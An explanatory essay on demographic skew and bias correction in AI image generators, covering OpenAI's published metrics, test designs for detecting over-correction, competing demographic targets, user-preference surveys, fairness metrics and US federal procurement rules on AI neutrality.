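OpenAI's March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card is its most detailed published account of demographic skew in its image generators. The addendum compares GPT-4o's image generator with DALL-E 3 on two main scores. The first, which OpenAI calls the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, is the share of prompts that produce more than one gender, race or skin tone in 20 attempts. The second is entropy, scaled from 0 to 1.

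Neither score could reveal a reversal. A set of 20 images counts as heterogeneous whether it shows nineteen men and one woman or nineteen women and one man. Passing is also easy, since a generator that drew a woman only 5% of the time would still produce at least one in 20 attempts about 64% of the time.

Entropy rises with every step towards equal shares, whatever the intended target. If the target for critical care doctors is the US figure of 27% women, raising their share from 10% to 50% moves the gap from −17 to +23 points while entropy rises to its maximum. Entropy would eventually fall if a correction went far beyond an even split, so it can help detect extreme overshoot. OpenAI writes that there is no single correct balance and that it doesn't expect results at either extreme, yet it names higher entropy and more heterogeneous outputs as its measures of progress on gender.

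The addendum does give each group's share of the images, "for information purposes". An outsider can use these shares to calculate each group's signed gap from a chosen target. The shares also show changes that the main scores don't. In pictures of individuals, entropy for race rose from 0.13 to 0.36 between the two models, which OpenAI counts as an improvement, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%.

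The share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%. Black people make up roughly 13% of the US population, so if that is the target, the share went from about 13 points too low to about 6 points too high. This fits the pattern of an inversion, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the rise to a correction. It also doesn't give the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

The gender shares combine many prompts, and the published numbers imply that opposite skews partly cancelled out. Women made up 21% of the images from GPT-4o's generator. If that share had been the same on every prompt, entropy would have been 0.74, but the published average is 0.27. For two groups, entropy is at least twice the share of the rarer one, so images showing whichever gender was rarer for their prompt made up at most 13.5% of the total. Women made up 21%, so they must have been the majority on some prompts.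 This assumes that OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and weighted prompts equally, as its description suggests. The addendum doesn't identify the prompts where women were the majority, which could be stereotyped ones such as "a nurse" or ones where a correction overshot.

Every prompt in OpenAI's separate test, such as "the founding fathers", has only one right answer. The test can therefore show when a model adds variety that contradicts the facts, but not when it reverses a skew on prompts that leave demographics or culture open.

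OpenAI's later system cards leave out demographic skew, although the company evidently has the methods to test for a reversal. For the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card, published in September 2026, OpenAI ran the same prompts through its new and old models, compared the results pair by pair and marked which differences were statistically significant. It did this for violence, sexual content and other breaches of its rules, but published no such comparison for the demographics of the people in the pictures.

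### A test that could show an inversion

A valid test needs a target, set before anyone generates an image, and a tolerance around it. Smith and colleagues ask researchers who claim to have achieved fairness to state both, account for uncertainty and justify the target. A claim of inverted bias needs the same support, because the direction of a skew depends on the target chosen.

The tester then runs the same prompts through the same version of the model with the correction on and off. If the system allows it, each pair of images should start from the same random noise, so that fewer other things differ between them. The tester should try several wordings of each request and report a signed gap with a margin of error for every wording.

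People also need to label a random sample of the images made with and without the correction, without knowing which set each image came from. The tester can then estimate the classifier's errors on each set and adjust that set's share. Yin and colleagues show that such checks are practical. In one, 15 people labelled 300 images, with three independent judgements for each, and a second check covered 1,000 images. Those checks were of object colours, though, and people are likely to disagree more about race. For culture, the labellers would have to come from the places shown.

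An invented result for one prompt shows what would count as proof. The target is 50% women, with a tolerance of 5 points either way, and each set has 400 images. The shares are adjusted for classifier error, and the margins cover only sampling error.

| Correction | Women | Signed gap | 95% range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 30% | −20 | −24 to −16 |
| On | 62% | +12 | +7 to +17 |

Both ranges lie entirely outside the tolerance, on opposite sides of the target, and only the correction differs between the two sets. If the share with the correction on had been 57%, the range would have run from +2 to +12. Women would then be over-represented, but the tester couldn't tell whether the excess was larger than the tolerance.

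Yin and colleagues' study comes close to this design, with fixed prompts, matched images where possible, signed changes and human checks. But it compares each fast model with the slower one it replaces and sets no target, so it can show that a default moved and in which direction, though not whether it moved too far. Anyone with enough computing power could add a target and run the full test on an open model. For a closed product, the company would have to run it or give an outside auditor a version with the correction switched off.

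## Is there a neutral target, and who should choose one?

People can disagree about what a generator should have drawn even when they agree on what it drew. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) gives the example of a request for ten pictures of chief executives. If the aim is to match current statistics, one picture should show a woman, because women run about 10% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If the aim is equal shares, five should show women. If the aim is to promote a group that is rare in the job, all ten might show women.

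### Seven targets for one prompt

A developer could correct towards any of at least seven targets. For the prompt "a CEO", they imply these shares of women:

| Target | Women | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Two genders |
| World population | About 50% | Women's share of humanity |
| The user's country | 50.5% | US population |
| The workforce | About 10% | Fortune 500 |
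| The historical record | 0% | Fortune 500 before 1972 |
| The training data left alone | 0% | Uncorrected Stable Diffusion |
| Deliberate over-representation | Up to 100% | The developer's policy |

The historical figure applies only if the prompt is set in the past, such as "a CEO in 1960". Katharine Graham of the Washington Post became the first woman to run a Fortune 500 company in 1972. The figure for Stable Diffusion comes from He et al., whose uncorrected pictures of chief executives all showed men.

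Some of these targets can't be turned into a number without a further decision. "The workforce" could mean the heads of the largest companies, the heads of all companies, or the people now training for such jobs. Leaving the training data alone is also ambiguous, because a model can exaggerate the skew in its data, as one did for "engineer". Deliberate over-representation specifies which group to show more often, but not how much more often.

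The population targets agree with equal shares here only because women are about half of almost every population. For race, the targets diverge. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) gives an example target for "a doctor", apparently based on US figures, that is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Equal shares among those four groups would raise the Asian share to 25%. Matching the whole US population would cut it to 6 or 7%, and matching the world would raise it to nearly 60%, the share of humanity that lives in Asia.

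### One shift, several verdicts

Suppose that a correction lowers the share of white people in a generator's pictures from 90% to 43%. The case is invented, although separate audits of DALL-E 3 have found both shares on different prompts. Whether the skew has reversed depends on the target:

| Target | White share in the target | Gap before | Gap after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A past group that was all white | 100% | −10 | −57 | Existing deficit made worse |
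| Model left alone | 90% | 0 | −47 | New skew |
| US doctors | 55.2% | +34.8 | −12.2 | Inversion |
| Equal shares, white and non-white | 50% | +40 | −7 | Inversion |
| Equal shares among four groups | 25% | +65 | +18 | Incomplete correction |
| World population | About 15% | +75 | +28 | Incomplete correction |

Nobody counts race worldwide, so the 15% is an assumption, but any plausible figure is well below 43%. An auditor who uses equal shares as the target can reach either verdict, depending on how many groups they recognise.

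A shift reverses a skew only if the target lies between the old share and the new one. Here, the correction is an inversion for any target between 43% and 90%, and incomplete for any target below 43%. A critic who calls it an overcorrection and a developer who calls it unfinished might agree on every measurement and disagree only about the target.

Some corrections overshoot so far that the choice of target hardly matters. Nizam and Davis tested EntiGen, an older method that adds fixed wording to the prompt, on an open version of Stable Diffusion. In pictures of ten high-status jobs such as doctor, the uncorrected model gave fewer than 2% of people dark skin. With EntiGen, 78% had dark skin. If the target is an equal split between light, medium and dark skin, the share with dark skin went from about 32 points below the target to 45 points above it. Any other target between 2% and 78% would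 also show an inversion. Both sets of pictures came from the same model, so a change of version can't explain the reversal.

Nizam and Davis attribute the overshoot to skewed captions, as Fraser's team did for its own results. They add that words for light skin have almost no effect on the picture.

### The argument against neutrality

The case that no target is neutral takes five steps:

1. A prompt such as "a CEO" leaves gender open, but the pictures have to show somebody, so any large set of them contains some share of women.
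2. Two reasonable standards assign different shares to this prompt, such as 10% for the workforce and 50% for equal shares.
3. No single share can equal both. Pictures with 10% women fall 40 points short of equal shares, pictures with 50% exceed the workforce by 40, and a compromise of 30% misses each by 20.
4. Leaving the model alone also produces a share. It depends on which pictures people posted and captioned, which ones the developer's filters removed, and how far training exaggerated the most common type.
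5. Every set of pictures therefore fits some standards better than others, including the set that comes from doing nothing.

Randomising the people in the pictures still requires someone to choose how likely each group is to appear. Refusing to draw anyone would avoid that choice but make the product useless. Asking the user leaves the choice to them.

People are most likely to resist the fourth step, because leaving a model untouched doesn't seem like a decision. Ferreira's account of unmarked groups helps explain why. If viewers see a white man in a suit as simply "a CEO", they don't notice that the picture shows a particular race and gender, so a correction seems to introduce both for the first time.

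The argument does not prove that all targets are equally good. A developer may have better reasons for one than for another, even if no target can satisfy everyone. The argument also doesn't apply to prompts about a known past group. The American founders were all white men, so an accurate picture of them would show only white men. And it has little force when the standards nearly agree. In images of "people", the target share of women differs by only about a percentage point whether it is based on equal shares, the world population or the US population, so a generator could meet all three within any practical tolerance.

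Ferreira, by contrast, argues that a vague prompt such as "a technology conference" has no correct mix of people, since a conference in Silicon Valley and one in Nairobi would draw different crowds. He says this doesn't make everything a generator shows wrong, because there is no standard for it to fail. In his view, the bias lies in the pattern across many pictures, such as who appears as the speaker and who appears only in the audience.

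This approach lets an auditor find a problem without deciding the right share for each prompt. In Nizam and Davis's tests, more than 80% of the people in pictures for prompts such as "a smiling person" had one of the two lightest of six skin types, while people "suspected of a crime" tended to have dark skin. But the comparison assumes that smiling people and suspects should have a similar mix of skin types, and a developer who wants to remove the difference still has to choose a distribution for both prompts.

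### How this differs from the theorems about fair prediction

Computer scientists have proved better-known results showing that some measures of fairness can't all be met at once, but those concern predictions about real people. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who will reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. The program flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend, or 20%, but only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. Equalising these two rates would make one of the other two measures unequal, unless the groups reoffended at the same rate or the program made no errors.

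These error rates do not exist for generated images, because a generated doctor has no true identity or future behaviour for a program to get wrong. The argument about images requires only that one share can't equal two different numbers. Although the theorems do not apply to a perfect predictor, even a perfect image generator would need a target.

### Statistical accuracy as the neutral choice

Supporters of statistical accuracy can argue that anyone can check the figures and that the figures don't depend on the developer's ideals. Pictures that match the workforce also don't mislead people about who does a job. Richter and colleagues' study is the main evidence that users want statistical accuracy.

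They recruited 719 people in the United States, representative in age, sex and ethnicity, and registered the design in advance. Participants first answered 15 questions about the makeup of various groups. Six were about the share of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, "kindergartners", thieves and terrorists, and the other nine were there to disguise the study's purpose. (Participants estimated that 21% of kindergartners were men, so they evidently took the word to mean teachers.) Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of one of the six categories. Each picture showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and participants chose the mix they found appropriate.

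In every category, the average choice was closer than an equal split to the shares participants believed were real. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average choice did not differ significantly from those estimates. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. Only 5% of all participants chose equal shares where they thought the real shares were unequal.

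The breakdown for individual categories is less tidy:

| Appropriate mix, according to participants | CEO | Firefighter | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share they believed was real | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| Nearer to equal, with the same majority | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| Equal shares | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| The majority gender becomes the minority | 16% | 10% | 12% |
| An even larger majority | 12% | 37% | 18% |

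The remaining participants in each category did not think the expected gender was in the majority. For CEOs, 64% wanted more women than they believed there were. The average participant estimated 20% women and wanted about 34%. Richter and colleagues suggest that many people who missed their own estimate by ten points had forgotten it. But forgetting should produce errors in both directions, and for CEOs most of the errors were towards more women. The headline finding therefore fits firefighters better than CEOs.

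Participants also preferred reality as they perceived it. They estimated that 20% of CEOs were women, which is double the Fortune 500 figure, though the question covered CEOs in general. A generator that matched the Fortune 500 would have shown them fewer women CEOs than they thought was accurate and far fewer than they wanted.

The study covered one country and one attribute. It asked about a picture of ten people, and the answers may not reflect what someone expects from a portrait of one person. Asking for estimates first may have drawn people's choices towards those estimates, despite the disguise. Richter and colleagues say that preferences can't settle what is fair, and that people might change their preferences after reflecting on the underlying principles.

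If the target is perceived reality, the generator's pictures could also gradually change users' beliefs, and so change the target. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in the real world.

Accurate statistics are sometimes a poor guide too. Nizam and Davis declined to use US arrest records as a target for the prompt "a person suspected of a crime", because arrests partly reflect how police choose whom to stop. For other prompts, such as "a happy person", no statistics exist.

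### Correcting an unjust record as a duty

The same objection applies to respectable jobs. Ferreira attributes the shortage of women and minorities in technology and leadership to past exclusion and continuing discrimination. If that is right, a generator that matches the demographics of the workforce reproduces the results of injustice, and its pictures may help sustain that injustice by shaping whom people expect to see in each job.

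Richter and colleagues review several versions of this position in earlier work. Hacker, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that a generator that mostly shows white men in important jobs can have a discriminatory effect over time, even if no single picture discriminates. They leave open which measure of fairness to use but want more diversity than current models offer. Friedrich's team suggests that temporary over-representation, for instance in advertisements, could make people more aware of discrimination.

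Philosophers have defended affirmative action in hiring on two main grounds. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended it as compensation for past exclusion, but an extra picture of a female CEO doesn't compensate any woman for a job she didn't get. Thomas Nagel's appeal to the common good transfers better to pictures, because it could cover them if they do widen people's expectations.

Critics can reply that pictures of a fairer world hide the injustice they are supposed to correct. Someone who sees women in half of all pictures of CEOs might conclude that women are no longer under-represented in the job. Gemini's racially varied German soldiers are an extreme case, because they put Nazi uniforms on members of groups that the Nazis persecuted and killed. "Temporary" over-representation also needs a rule for when to stop, and none of these proposals includes one.

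Few survey participants shared this aim, though it had more support than equal shares did. Across all six categories, 12% wanted the majority gender to become the minority. But the survey can't refute the position, since a duty to correct an injustice would remain even though most people preferred the existing pattern.

### User choice

If no distribution suits everyone, developers could let each user pick one. OpenAI admitted that DALL-E 3's default mix of people might match no actual culture or region, and warned in the system card that automatic changes to a prompt may not suit the user's preferences. It said it expected to help users customise how ChatGPT works with the image generator.

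The admission undercuts any claim that the correction made DALL-E 3 accurate. But a mix that matches no country could still be a reasonable compromise for a product used in most of them. OpenAI presented the mix as a value judgement, a deliberate choice to show a broad range of people.

User choice has limits as well. A user who types only "a doctor" still gets the developer's default, so somebody has to choose that default. Users can also choose stereotyped targets, and people who had no say in the choice will see the resulting pictures in advertisements and textbooks. User choice is also of little use unless the generator draws each group equally well when the prompt names it, a standard that Smith and colleagues call performance parity. Supporters of every target could accept this standard because it doesn't require a view about what share of the images each group should have, but it doesn't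 determine who appears when the prompt names no group.

A default that the developer states openly and users can easily override is probably more defensible. It still isn't neutral, but users and auditors can see which standard the developer favoured and argue about it.

### Methods for stating and checking a target

Nizam and Davis's method, target-based prompting, lets the user choose equal shares, the statistics for a country or a custom mix as the target. A language model looks up the figures and records its sources and its confidence in them. The program then divides the pictures among more specific prompts in the chosen proportions. For 100 pictures and the example target for "a doctor", it would request 55 white, 20 Asian, 6 Black and 19 other doctors. If the language model finds no reliable figures, the program uses equal shares of six skin types.

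Afterwards the program compares each group's share p with its target q:

alignment error = Σ(p − q)²

If the target is one third each for light, medium and dark skin, a set of pictures with 50% light, 30% medium and 20% dark skin has an error of about 0.047. On the open model where EntiGen overshot, target-based prompting cut the average error from 0.129 to 0.030, while EntiGen raised it to 0.378. Across four generators, target-based prompting reduced the error by an average of between 69% and 91%.

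Like entropy, this score doesn't show which way the skew runs, so pictures that are 20% light, 30% medium and 50% dark would also score 0.047. The prompts also name races, while the check measures skin tone. Nizam and Davis did not test whether the added words changed clothing or settings. Their program labels the fallback "demographically neutral", but a target of equal shares across six skin types is as much a choice as any other, and it matches no country's population.

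A correction can meet separate targets for gender and race and still leave people out. Suppose half of the pictures show white men and half show Black women. Women make up 50% and Black people make up 50%, yet there are no white women or Black men. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) address this in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*. Their measure compares the pictures with a reference set and reports the largest difference it can find:

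MPR = max |average of c over the pictures − average of c over the reference set|

In the simplest case, c is a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a white woman?", scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the maximum is taken over a chosen list of questions. If the reference set has 25% in each of the four groups, the questions about gender alone and race alone give a difference of zero, but the question about white women gives 0.25. Longer lists can detect omissions of narrower groups but need more pictures. Jung and colleagues also use the measure as a training goal, to make the generator's output more balanced.

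The reference set can change with the prompt. For "a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", it would contain only men, so the measure would not penalise a generator for leaving out women. For "CEO", it could contain equal shares of men and women. This avoids applying one rule to every prompt, but someone still has to supply the reference set, which Jung and colleagues call a main challenge. They suggest sampling from a balanced collection of faces or from national or international statistics, but these would give the same pictures different scores.

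Showing users the revised prompt is simpler. A user who asked for "a family" and saw that the system had specified five ethnicities could remove or change them before the system generated an image. But a single revised prompt doesn't reveal the target. A system that adds "Black woman" to 5% of requests and one that adds it to 80% can both produce the same revised prompt, so the developer would also have to publish the proportions. Corrections made by retraining the model add no words to the prompt, so showing it wouldn't reveal them.

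Kiden and colleagues leave judgments about culture to the people depicted. Their workshops and evaluations together involved 59 people from 19 countries, and the scores and discussions showed disagreement within communities as well as between them. They oppose a single universal score partly because developers who all optimise for the same ranking may make the same choices and exclude the same people. Their method suits prompts that name a culture, since Kenyans can judge pictures of Kenya. It helps less with a prompt like "a living room", which names no place, because no community has a special claim to decide how often its own homes should appear.

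### Neutrality in US federal rules

The US government has made neutrality a condition of buying AI systems. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Its opening section cites a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. The order attributes these changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Google attributed them to a missing exemption.

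Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order uses pictures as examples, but it defines the models it covers as ones that generate "natural-language responses". The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. For image generators, it requires only that agencies use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. A language model that revises prompts for an image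 generator might still fall under the main rules.

Sellers of language models must provide an acceptable use policy, documents summarising the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

The OMB guidance is in force and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and several have issued their own rules:

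- The Department of Energy put the guidance into effect for its contracts with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), dated 8 May.
- The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, brought in a standard AI clause on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow. During consultation on a draft, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised objections, some of them to its "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.
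- The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but that officials may adapt the wording.

Neither the order nor the OMB guidance sets a demographic target, and neither gives percentages, a reference population or an allowed deviation. Historical accuracy determines what a picture of the founders should show, but a request for a picture of "a doctor" is not clearly a request for facts, and neither principle specifies what share of the doctors pictured should be women.

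The wording may nonetheless favour some targets. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. A strict reader could treat any correction as manipulation, which would make the uncorrected model the default target. The neutrality principle also applies only to judgements that developers intentionally build in, so a skew inherited from training data would presumably be allowed.

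The order can be read more leniently, because it directs OMB to let sellers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. OMB also dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated that principle, though they remain in the order.

Suppose three companies each offer the government a system that can draw "a CEO". The first company matches the Fortune 500, so its system draws 10% women, and it cites accuracy. The second leaves its model alone, gets no women, and says it built in no judgement. The third company's system draws 50% women, and the company discloses the instruction that produces this result. Each could plausibly claim to be neutral under the order, although their shares of women range from 0% to 50%.
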